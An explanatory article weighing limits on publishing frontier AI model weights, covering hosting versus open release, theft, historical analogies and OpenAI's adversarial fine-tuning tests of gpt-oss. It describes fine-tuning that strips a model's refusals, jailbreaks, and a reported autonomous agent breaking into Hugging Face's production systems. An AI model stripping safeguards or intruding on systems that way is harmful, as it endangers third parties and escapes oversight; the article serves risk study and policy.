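# Limits on a developer's right to publish frontier AI model weights

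## What it means to publish a model's weights

Chatbots, coding agents and similar AI systems run on models, which are very large collections of numbers called weights. A developer sets the weights by training the model on text, images and other data, and controls them once training ends. It can keep the weights on its own machines and let people use the model over the internet, which makes the model closed, or post them for anyone to download, which makes it open-weight. The dispute is over whether the developer alone should make that choice when the model is a frontier model, one of the most capable at the time, and could help people do serious harm.

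### What it takes to run and change a model

A model's weights are numerical values that it learns during training and that determine how it turns an input into an output, according to a 2024 report on open models by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department. In a language model, software cuts text into short pieces called tokens, passes them through many layers of arithmetic involving the weights, and produces a probability for each possible next token. Nobody can read a fact about chemistry or a habit of politeness off the numbers. 快刀青衣 (2026), in *老板让我部署免费的K3，我先算了一笔“承担不起”的机房账*, an article for Chinese readers on the cost of running a free model, contrasts the enormous grids of figures in a weight file with source code, which a programmer can read line by line. But anyone who has the file can use it without reading it, and with enough hardware and standard software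 it works as well as the owner's copy.

The hard part of running a published model is getting the hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI published in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion weights and takes up about 1.56 terabytes. It uses only about 103 billion weights for any one token, but different tokens use different parts of the model, so the whole model has to be in fast memory at once. AMD (2026), the chipmaker, showed on publication day that it fits on eight of AMD's accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI, with 288 gibibytes of memory each. AMD was checking that the model worked and made no claim about speed. Moonshot itself recommends at least 64 accelerators, which 快刀青衣 estimates would cost about 17 million yuan (roughly $2.4 million). 凤凰网's *没两辆劳斯莱斯幻影，别想部署开源大模型* (2026), a similar costing from a Chinese news portal, puts the chips alone at 25.6 million yuan.

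The figure of eight is probably more relevant for judging who could misuse a published model, because a small group that wants answers only for itself can tolerate a slower machine than the 64 accelerators a business with many customers would want. Other strong open-weight models need less hardware than Kimi K3 does at the scale Moonshot recommends. 凤凰网 estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro needs 16 Nvidia H200 chips and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 needs eight; both companies are Chinese. Cloud companies also rent out the machines, so users don't have to buy them.

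Compression further reduces the hardware needed to run a model. Quantization, the usual method, stores each weight with less precision. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026) gives the size of Kimi K3's successor as 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits per weight and about 1.4 terabytes at four bits. Even the smaller version is far too large for a consumer graphics card.

Anyone who has the weights can also change the model. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new examples, can add a language, a specialism or a tone of voice. NTIA notes that it typically takes much less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch. Some methods cost even less because they leave the original weights alone and train only a small add-on. Fine-tuning can also remove a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, sometimes by accident. *Beyond the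 Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites research in which well-meaning users weakened a model's safety training through small and apparently harmless changes, and standard tests often failed to detect the damage.

Distillation trains one model on the outputs of another, so that it picks up some of the other's abilities. It also works to some extent on closed models, because it needs only their outputs. An owner that hosts its model can watch for customers who collect outputs in bulk, but once the weights are public, anyone can generate as many as they like.

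### Degrees of access

"Open" and "closed" leave out several arrangements in between.

| Access | What the user gets | What the owner can still do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted use | Answers over the internet | See requests, refuse users, change or withdraw the model | OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra |
| Hosted fine-tuning | A customised version that stays on the owner's machines | Everything possible under hosted use, plus inspect the user's training examples | OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023 |
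| Gated weights | The files, after vetting and under conditions | Choose the recipients, and sue those who break the conditions | Meta's LLaMA in February 2023 |
| Open weights | The files, usually under a licence | Sue over breaches of the licence | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| Fully open source | The files, the training code and the data, with broad freedom to reuse them | Very little | Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI |

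Most models that companies advertise as open source are only open-weight. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, notes that open-source software must meet ten criteria and that the licence for Meta's Llama 2, for example, does not meet them all. Without the training data and code, outsiders cannot rebuild an open-weight model or check what went into it. This matters a good deal to scientists but much less to people worried about misuse, because the weights alone are enough to run and alter the model.

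Hosting a model doesn't guarantee safety either. NTIA cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to remove protections from GPT-4. Because OpenAI hosted the model, it could respond by changing the service.

An owner can also offer one model in several ways at once, or move it along the scale over time. Millward (2026) reports in *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* that Amazon's Ergo is available both as a hosted service on Amazon's cloud and as a free download. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* announced hosted access in October 2026 and promised the weights by 4 November, twelve days later. According to NTIA, such staged releases are meant to give problems time to surface before access widens. Twelve days is short for that purpose, since the research NTIA quotes estimates that substantial study takes weeks, months or sometimes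 years. An owner can open a closed model at any time but cannot close it again afterwards.

### What the owner gives up

A company that hosts a model controls every user's access to it. The company can log requests, and if it notices, for example, that one account has spent several days asking for the parts of an intrusion tool, it can close that account. When somebody finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets around the model's refusals, the company can retrain the model or add a filter, and the fix reaches everyone at once. As a last resort, it can switch the model off.

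Publication ends all of this for the published version. Downloaders run the model on machines the owner cannot see. This privacy appeals to hospitals and banks that do not want to send their records to an AI company, and NTIA counts it as a benefit, but it also hides misuse. The owner can write a licence that forbids certain users or purposes, but to enforce it the owner has to find violators and take them to court. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. The owner can publish a corrected version, but nobody has to switch to it.

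A developer cannot recall weights once others have downloaded them. It can take the files down from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, but this doesn't delete the copies on other people's disks. The French company Mistral released its Mixtral 8x7B model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server that anyone could order shut down.

The larger a model is, the more control over it survives publication. NTIA observes that large and heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where takedown requests are more effective than against a file on a laptop. Some control over a model as big as Kimi K3 therefore remains, but it passes from the owner to the companies that rent out the machines. These companies operate in many countries and may not know what their customers are running.

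Developers use training, filters and monitoring to stop a model from helping with harmful acts. Filters and monitoring run on the hosting service, so someone who downloads the weights gets only the safeguards that come from what training put into the weights or kept out of them. For example, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed hacking material from the model's training data before releasing the weights. Every downloader gets this kind of safeguard, but one with suitable data can try to train the missing skill back in.

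### Two reasons for secrecy

Owners have a commercial reason to keep weights secret, because training a frontier model is expensive and a rival with the weights gets the product without that expense. This secrecy protects the owner's property, so the owner can give it up, and may have good business reasons to. Amazon (2026) says it released Ergo because some customers want to run a model on their own hardware or adapt it to their own data, and Amazon also rents out computers to run it on. If property were the only thing at stake, outsiders would have little reason to object when a company publishes its own weights.

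The other reason to keep weights secret is to protect people who may never have dealt with the owner. If a model could help a novice break into a hospital's network, keeping its weights secret protects the hospital and its patients. On what might be called the hazardous-material view, some models' weights need guarding because of what others could do with them, whatever the weights are worth as property. An owner that publishes such a model's weights gives up the patients' protection along with its own, without the patients' agreement.

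A model's commercial value is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. A model that writes superb advertising copy could be worth billions and endanger nobody, while a small model that specialises in designing viruses might be very dangerous and have hardly any market. So a company's choice to guard its weights closely or give them away is only weak evidence of how hazardous they are.

Third parties' lack of consent is not enough to show that an owner may not publish a model's weights. Carmakers and chemical suppliers put strangers at risk without their consent, and the law mostly allows this when the risk is reasonable. Third parties also benefit from published models, and sometimes they are the same ones who bear the risk. The hospital, for example, may want a model it can run privately. The hazard argument does show that the risk to outsiders counts, and that an owner's willingness to bear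 its own losses doesn't justify that risk. How large the risk is, and who should decide whether it is acceptable, remain open questions.

### From LLaMA to the publishers of 2026

Both reasons came up in the episode that brought the question to public attention. In February 2023 Meta released LLaMA, a set of four language models with between 7 and 65 billion weights, but gave the files only to researchers it approved case by case. In early March somebody posted a download link on 4chan, and copies spread across the internet, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. Fortune (2023), citing Vice, called it the first leak of a major technology firm's proprietary model. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst possible position, because the model was still fairly closed to the general public but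 available to any malicious actor who looked for it.

Meta (2023) responded with a legal notice to the code-sharing site GitHub, in which it claimed exclusive property rights in LLaMA and stated that nobody could distribute the model without written permission. GitHub soon received a counter-notice denying any infringement.

In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley raised concerns about fraud, malware and harassment (U.S. Senate, 2023). They asked what risk assessment Meta had carried out and whether it had considered hosted access instead. They granted that open models help research and competition, but objected that a developer can adapt a closed model in response to abuse, whereas a released one stays available to criminals permanently. Their evidence was modest. LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son in need of money,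 which ChatGPT refused to do. Meta went on to publish Llama 2 and later models for general download. This removed the property objection, which Meta was free to drop, but the senators' objection about misuse still applied.

The models are now far more capable, and more companies publish them. DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026 under the MIT licence, one of the most permissive in software. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June and has since released GLM-5.3. Meta returned to open weights in August with Muse Glimmer, and Moonshot put the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face in early November. Amazon released Ergo, which has 1.1 trillion weights, on 1 December. It is the first open-weight model the company has developed itself, according to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026). Mistral has also published Large 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google generally keep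 their most advanced models closed (Fortune, 2026).

The gap between open and closed models depends on the test. In Amazon's published comparison, the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro scores 63.3 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests agents on command-line tasks, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scores 65.2. On Amazon's own test of very long tasks, the highest-scoring open-weight model, Ergo, gets 20.5, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 gets 72.6.

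### The questions a release raises

Someone who has to judge a proposed release, whether inside the company or in a ministry or court, needs answers to these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Does the case for guarding weights against thieves also justify limiting what their owner may do with them?
2. What can people make the model do once they are free to alter it, and can testers find that out beforehand?
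3. How much would this release add to what people can already do with existing models and tools, given that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by only about four months on average since January 2026, by Epoch AI's measure?
4. What would researchers, businesses and the public lose if the weights stayed secret, a loss that Nvidia and other companies stressed in an open letter in July 2026?
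5. What does the law already require of an owner that wants to publish?
6. In the United States, does the Constitution protect the publication of weights as speech?
7. If some limit is justified, who should apply it, at what level of danger should it begin, and how could anyone enforce it against copies and against publishers abroad?

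## From guarding weights against theft to limiting their owner

Few people object when a developer guards a dangerous model against thieves. It is much more contentious to claim that the developer must also refrain from giving the same model away, although the weights end up outside its control either way. The argument from theft to publication goes like this:

1. The weights of some models would let whoever holds them do grave harm to third parties.
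2. Keeping those weights secret therefore protects the public.
3. An owner cannot waive a protection that it owes to other people.
4. Publication hands the weights to everyone the owner was guarding them from.
5. So the owner has no unlimited right to publish them.

The conclusion applies only to models that really are dangerous. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, proposes withholding weights only in its top tier and keeping the lower tiers open. The conclusion also doesn't settle who should decide about a release. Even this modest conclusion depends on every premise, and some premises are much better supported than others.

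### Does secrecy protect the public?

RAND, an American research organisation, makes the most detailed case for securing weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It interviewed 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government about how attackers might steal weights and how to stop them. One reason it gives for securing weights is the money spent on training, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The other is the security of the wider public. Someone who has the weights can run the model with only enough computing power and the model's architecture (the layout of its layers), which the weights may reveal. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) adds national competitiveness, since a rival country that stole the weights could wipe out years of technological lead.

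The commercial reason for guarding weights doesn't count against publication, because the owner can give up its own profits. National competitiveness is a reason against publication, since foreign rivals can download the model too, but a country can lose its lead without anyone being harmed in the way the argument requires. Only the risk of abuse applies fully to publication. RAND notes that there is no point in securing particular copies of a public model, but it does not conclude that owners should keep their models closed. It recommends basing the decision to publish on whether the model's risks justify controlling access.

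RAND's interviews are better evidence about theft than about harm. RAND described the assessment of large-scale risk as a nascent field, and one of its authors, Sella Nevo, told VentureBeat in *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that models might plausibly have significant national security importance within two years. There is now more evidence of harm, at least from hacking. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) reports that OpenAI's investigation traced the break-in mainly to an internal research model that the company was testing with reduced safeguards. Anyone who had that model's weights could also have run it with reduced safeguards. So the premise that some weights would let their holders do serious harm looks sound.

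It is harder to show that secrecy prevents the harm, partly because owners may not be able to keep determined thieves out. Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, grants that state attackers have enormous resources, citing the Stuxnet cyberattack, which reportedly cost around a billion dollars, but he still considers weights a good thing to protect. RAND gives a practical reason for thinking so: the files are very large, and most staff can work with a model without being able to copy it. Muffett calls RAND's advice good security policy but "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights, which he expects to become a commodity as the Unix operating system did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of weights as of December 2025, but this is only mildly reassuring, since a competent spy would try to leave no evidence.

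Rivals can also build an equivalent model without stealing anything. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, matching a model after two years takes an eighth as much computing power. The techniques behind these savings are harder to guard than weights, because they can leak through a conversation or a glimpse of a screen. Secrecy therefore delays rivals, and the length of the delay depends on who they are.

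Commey models this with two groups, sophisticated attackers and ordinary defenders, who each look for a substitute for a model they can't download. A government agency or criminal gang may be able to steal the weights, distil the hosted model or buy access through a middleman. A volunteer who maintains open-source software usually can't. In Commey's illustrative baseline, attackers find a substitute after 1.05 years on average and defenders after 1.43. After one year, an attacker has about a 61% chance of having one and a defender about 50%. These rates are assumptions, and nobody has measured the real ones. If they are roughly right, secrecy delays defenders more than it delays the most capable attackers. It holds back opportunists most, because they have no other way to get the capability, and that may be reason enough to withhold a model that could help amateurs kill people.

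### What the owner owes to other people

People can waive their own rights but not anyone else's. Applying this to weights is difficult because it requires showing that the owner owes the public protection. A farmer's row of poplars may shelter the neighbouring farm from the wind, but the farmer can usually still cut them down. If the public's benefit from the secrecy of weights is similarly incidental, the owner is free to publish them.

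Publishing a dangerous model seems worse than felling poplars, because it gives people a new means of doing harm. But the harm happens only if somebody else decides to commit a crime, and most of the blame then falls on the criminal. A hardware shop isn't responsible for every burglary that involves one of its crowbars. People expect more care from a shop that sells explosives, where misuse is easier to foresee and the damage is greater.

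So an owner probably owes strangers a duty not to expose them to unreasonable risk. This weakens the premise about waiver, because judging whether a risk is unreasonable requires estimating its size and what the public would get in return. The premise still rules out the defence that the owner consents and nobody else's view matters.

The owner's commercial interests are also a reason to distrust its judgement of what is reasonable. Commey points out that a company that hosts its model earns subscription revenue and collects usage data whether or not secrecy makes anyone safer, so it may keep weights closed when the public would be better off with them. A company that publishes its weights may attract developers or undercut a competitor while other people suffer the harm from misuse, so it may release too much.

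### How theft and publication differ

Theft and publication of model weights differ in most respects, but they share an important consequence. According to the *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025), a developer cannot shut down the systems that others build with its weights, whether it published them or they leaked.

A thief gets the weights before others do and has good reason to keep quiet. Banerjee argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state like Russia could not make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it lacks the hardware and scale to compete on price. A stolen model is more useful for private purposes, such as espionage. When a developer publishes weights, everyone can download them on the same day, though people who already have suitable hardware can use them first. Theft can also lead to publication,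 as more or less happened when someone posted the LLaMA files on 4chan.

Unlike a theft, publishing a model's weights makes them available to defenders, and the Hugging Face break-in shows why defenders might want them. The company's response team had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyse, and the commercial hosted models it tried first refused because the material contained real attack commands. The team completed the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model. Commey cautions that this was a single incident, not a controlled comparison.

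An owner can warn people before it publishes, whereas the victim of a theft may not know it has happened. OpenAI (2024) suggested that the developer of a severely dangerous model might notify infrastructure providers or limit access for a time before a wide release. It compared this to how security researchers customarily keep a newly found flaw quiet until the software's maker has had time to fix it.

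Outsiders can study a published model, look for its weaknesses and test the developer's claims about it, but nobody outside the thief's organisation can do this with a stolen copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also notes that a stolen model might come without any of the usual mitigations. Such a model may therefore be more dangerous than any version the owner would have released.

Most of these differences favour publication. The main exception is that publication gives the model to many more people. A spy agency that steals the weights is one more holder, though possibly a very dangerous one, while publication also reaches people who could never have stolen them. Theft is therefore more worrying when the danger is one side gaining a secret advantage, and publication is more worrying when a single reckless person could do enormous damage.

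*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) objects that keeping weights closed doesn't fix the underlying weakness, because fine-tuning can remove safeguards from hosted models too. But a host can respond to misuse. OpenAI and Microsoft detected and disrupted state-backed hackers who were using OpenAI's hosted models, and OpenAI argues that it couldn't have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own hardware.

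### Comparisons with older dangerous things

Supporters and opponents of limits both appeal to earlier technologies. The main differences are these:

| | Free to copy? | Possible to recall? | Easy to detect? | Good uses? | Private ownership? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published model weights | Yes, at almost no cost | No | Not on private machines | Very many | Yes, though copyright is doubtful |
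| Fissile material | No | Often, because it is physical and countable | Sometimes, by its radiation | Electricity, medicine, research | In the United States, under licence |
| Dangerous pathogens | Yes, with skill and a laboratory | Only before they spread | Not in a vial | Vaccines and other research | Yes, with strict controls on the worst |
| The H5N1 methods | Yes, once in print | No | No | Disease surveillance, vaccine research | Of the text, but not of the findings |
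| Strong encryption software | Yes | No | Often, but hard to stop | Banking, private communication | Yes, and much of it is free |

Nuclear material is the most popular comparison and in some ways the least apt. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age. These works commonly note that both technologies have peaceful uses and could do harm on a very large scale, but also that AI is intangible, hard to inspect and mostly in private hands. Some propose controlling AI chips as governments control uranium, but Hatz reports that releasing trained weights poses a danger with no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls. A country can't count copies of weights as it can count its plutonium, and giving weights away doesn't leave the giver with less.

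Pathogens are a closer analogy to model weights because they can multiply. Only two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, have international approval to keep live smallpox virus, yet scientists published its genome in the 1990s. Governments can accept that publication partly because making a virus from its genetic sequence takes skill and equipment. A similar compromise for weights is hard to imagine, because publishing the file gives anyone with suitable hardware a working model.

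The dispute over H5N1 bird flu research was about publication itself. By 2011, Ron Fouchier's team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's in Wisconsin had each made a version of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for humans. That December, a US advisory board recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* leave out the details that would let others repeat the work. Officials considered sending the full methods only to people who needed them, but found no practical way to do it. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Fouchier also had to get an export licence from the Dutch government. Both papers appeared in full by the end of June.

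People who favour limits can point out that scientists accepted an outside review before publishing, while their opponents can reply that the review ended in publication. No one found a way to share the methods selectively, which suggests that gating model weights may also fail, as it did when Meta tried it with LLaMA for about a week.

Encryption is the critics' favourite precedent. In the early 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a munition and restricted its export. Phil Zimmermann's program PGP spread abroad anyway after its release in 1991. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann but dropped the case in 1996, and by 2000 the government had relaxed most of the restrictions, after opposition that included court challenges. The controls got in the way of legitimate users and did little to stop foreigners from obtaining the software. But encryption mostly protects the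 people who use it. The government objected that it also protected criminals from surveillance, which is a different kind of hazard from a model that can plan and carry out an attack.

Model weights are about as easy to copy as encryption software, and the most dangerous might be as harmful as a pathogen. Counting and inspection work for uranium but are of little use once weights are public, so any control has to come before release. It also has to deal with foreign publishers, which the encryption rules failed to do.

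### The owner's claims and their limits

An owner might say that it paid for the model and can do what it likes with its property. The legal basis for this is uncertain. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) argues that weights may fall outside copyright, because the training process sets their values and no human writes them. But to publish the weights, the owner needs only the freedom to share them, which doesn't depend on copyright. Copyright would let it stop other people from copying them.

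Developers have a serious moral claim to that freedom. People don't normally have to justify giving something away, and anyone who wants to stop them should have to give a reason. Scientific freedom also supports publishing weights, since other researchers can't properly check claims about a model they can't examine. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that weights alone don't let outsiders reproduce a model's training, but some research on how models work does require direct access to the weights.

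Owning a dangerous material does not give someone an unlimited right to pass it on. The US government owned the country's nuclear fuel until the *Private Ownership of Special Nuclear Materials Act* (1964) allowed companies to own it, as Johnson (1964) explained in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*. The Act expressly preserved the government's power to regulate the material for national security and public health. Under *42 USC 2073*, the nuclear regulator issues licences to own, transfer or export it. A power company that owns enriched uranium therefore cannot give it to whomever it likes.

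The nuclear regulator can check who will receive the uranium, but nobody can check who will download published weights. An authority that licensed their publication would therefore have to judge the model as if anyone might get it. This makes a refusal easier to justify for the most dangerous models, but a refusal also shuts out every harmless user.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls it irresponsible to release the weights of models capable of creating weapons of mass destruction. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) cites a poll in which AI experts were split on whether to ban future open models that could be used to create such weapons. Someone can consider such a release irresponsible and still oppose a ban because they don't trust a government with that power.

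### The argument in reverse

The link between theft and publication can also weaken the case for strict security. If it is acceptable for anyone to download a model, it is hard to see how a thief who took a copy would endanger the public. Strict security for that model would then have to be justified as protecting the owner's profits or the country's lead over its rivals.

European policy partly follows this logic. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commits signatories to protect their most capable models against theft and unauthorised release. The commitment ends once the weights are public or the company has securely deleted them. It doesn't apply to a model that is less capable than one the public can already download.

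Preserving a national lead is a legitimate aim for a government, but it needs its own justification and has drawbacks. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that better security might plausibly speed up the race to build advanced AI, because countries have more to gain from winning if the loser can't steal the winner's model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also warns that keeping some models closed could concentrate a large amount of power.

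The reverse argument has two exceptions. A developer may be guarding a more dangerous version than the one it intends to publish, such as a research model without the usual safeguards. A model whose theft would be dangerous today may also be safe to publish in a year, after others have had time to prepare.

### Would one capability threshold be enough?

A single capability threshold for both security and publication would be convenient. Owners could publish any model below it, and would have to guard any model above it and keep it closed. But this rule would treat two models alike if testers placed them at exactly the same level of danger, even if one found flaws in widely used software and the other helped amateurs make a dangerous virus.

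Suppose that each owner gives its model to selected defenders immediately and to the public a year later. Commey has a formula for the chance that the defenders have their protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public:

μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Here μ is the yearly rate at which defenders finish their preparations, λ is the yearly rate at which attackers obtain a substitute, and τ is the delay before publication, in years. Commey's illustrative baseline sets λ at 0.95 and μ at 2.5, which means defenders take about five months on average. For the software model, these values give a 70% chance that defenders finish in time. If security is so poor that attackers need only three months on average (λ = 4), the chance falls to 38%. Because λ also covers routes other than theft, better security alone might not raise the chance all the way back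 to 70%. But it could be well worth having, even though the owner intends to publish the model.

For the virus model, preparation might mean developing vaccines and getting companies to screen orders for synthetic DNA. If this takes five years on average (μ = 0.2) and λ stays at 0.95, the chance of finishing in time is 12%. After a year, a developer could reasonably move the software model from strict security to publication, but not the virus model. Commey calls capability thresholds "a coherent trigger but an incomplete rule".

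The two models also need protection from different people. A state with its own biological weapons programme might gain little from stealing the virus model, but it could be careless with its copy, or a criminal could steal the model and post it online. Any model too dangerous to publish is therefore dangerous enough to guard. But some models worth guarding now, such as the software model, may be fit to publish later.

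Tse and colleagues, of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, argue that the thresholds for open-weight models may need to be lower than those for hosted ones. The owner of a hosted model can turn some users away, but a published model reaches both amateurs and well-funded organisations, and experts can remove its safeguards and share the modified version. They would also consider how well society can withstand the harm, so the same model could be too dangerous to release one year and acceptable the next. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in stages, first to vetted security partners, then more widely as a hosted service, and finally as downloadable weights.

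A regulator could still apply the same general standard to security and release. Under the EU code, that standard is whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and according to the *Code of Practice Explorer*, companies that sign the code also commit to using this assessment when they decide whether to make a model available. But the regulator would have to assess the risk of theft now separately from the risk of publication on a particular date, because different people would get the model and defenders would have had different amounts of time to prepare.

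## Testing what a published model can be made to do

A rule that lets owners publish some models and not others requires someone to measure how dangerous each model is. Developers often do this by sending the finished model harmful requests and counting how many it refuses. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) points out that this method is flawed for open weights because it tests the model as released, and an attacker can change the model before using it.

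Further training can greatly change how a model scores on a test of dangerous knowledge. Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tested gpt-oss, the open-weight model that the company released in August 2025. The model scored zero on one set of questions about creating biological threats because it refused to answer. After the team trained it further, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. Someone who saw only the first result might have thought the model had no dangerous knowledge.

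*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have further trained thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) mentions hundreds of such versions of gpt-oss alone. Even a novice can download one, so tests before a release should measure what the model can do after a capable stranger has altered it. Refusals may still put off casual users, but they shouldn't count for much in the decision to publish.

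### Setting up a worst-case test

A test of this kind has five steps:

1. Choose the harms to test for.
2. Decide how much money, skill and data the imagined attacker has.
3. Alter the model as that attacker would, and test the result.
4. Compare it with the models people can already get.
5. Apply a rule, written down beforehand, about which results would stop the release.

OpenAI tracks three kinds of severe risk: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. For gpt-oss, it tested the model's abilities in biology and hacking. It left out self-improvement because the model was far below a worrying level and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

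The tests for biology and hacking differ because OpenAI worries about different attackers in each. In biology it worries about a novice who could make a known pathogen with the model's help, so the tests measure knowledge that people normally pick up in a laboratory. In hacking it expects most of the catastrophic harm to come from skilled attackers who use AI to work on a larger scale, so the tests measure whether the model can carry out a long operation by itself.

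In the gpt-oss study, Wallace and colleagues assumed a strong attacker with technical expertise, good training infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a computing budget in the millions of dollars. They also assumed that the attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This limit is sensible, since someone who could do that would have little need for gpt-oss. A tester who assumes a much weaker attacker will pass more models, so a pass means little unless the tester also states the attacker's budget.

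The hardest step is deciding what would stop the release. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, and whether releasing it would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. In biology, High means that a model gives novices meaningful extra help towards creating known biological threats. OpenAI weighed the test scores together with the available safeguards and the ways an attack might happen.

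Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI judged the model against a shifting standard, under its own framework and without outside oversight. The objection seems fair, because a company that has already paid to train a model has a strong motive to accept a disappointing result. A rule written beforehand makes that harder to do.

### What OpenAI found

Further training easily brought gpt-oss's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to zero without reducing its general capabilities.

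The team then trained the model on specialist material and on using a web browser, to make it as good as possible at biology. Its scores rose substantially on many tests, partly because it had stopped refusing. It still did worse on most of them than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below High. The exception was a test of tacit laboratory knowledge, where it scored one point higher. It also did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average across these, the altered model did about as well as o3 and roughly three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a browser.

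Training gpt-oss for hacking achieved much less. The team used 264 capture-the-flag challenges, which are puzzles where the solver breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. The model's score on professional-level challenges rose slightly, but within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, neither model succeeded without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public source code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably couldn't.

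OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model did not reach High in either area, and the company published the weights.

The study is much better evidence than a count of refusals, though Wallace and colleagues list several gaps. Their hacking material included no previously unknown flaws in real software, they gave the model only simple tools, and some margins of error were several points wide. They also didn't fine-tune the rival open models, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison than it was, a safer error for a release decision than understating the danger.

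As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no frontier open-weight model besides gpt-oss whose developer had reported testing an adversarially fine-tuned version before release. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability within weeks of gpt-oss without presenting comparable evaluations. The two companies may have run such tests privately.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the weights

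A developer whose model fails the test can keep it closed or try to make the weights safer. Training a finished model to refuse harmful requests or forget dangerous knowledge doesn't work well against someone who can train it again. Researchers who invent such defences often report that the defences withstand hostile fine-tuning on thousands of examples. But Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attack them, even the best defences last only several hundred steps, each a small update to the weights.

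A more promising approach is to remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this for biology in *Deep Ignorance*. They searched every training document for words that often appear in papers relevant to biological threats. If a document contained at least two of these words, a small AI model judged whether it was about the dangerous subject. More than 90% of documents had fewer than two and skipped this second check, so the whole filter used less than 1% as much computing power as training. A stricter version skipped the model and removed every document with two or more of the words, about 8% of the main training set.

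The team then trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data, and tested them with fairly harmless questions that stand in for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models did much worse on these than the unfiltered one, and in one format no better than chance, but the team saw no decline in unrelated subjects. It then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on about 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. They resisted this more than ten times as well as models with the existing defences. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't restore the missing knowledge, although it quickly undid the best of the existing defences.

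This is impressive, but the attack took only about 17 hours on two chips, and anyone who can afford that can probably afford to run it for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think an attacker would mainly struggle to find good training material. The relatively harmless set of documents and questions they used cost its makers more than $200,000, and a truly dangerous set would probably be harder to assemble. Casper and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the filtering study, leave open whether this difficulty would slow attackers much.

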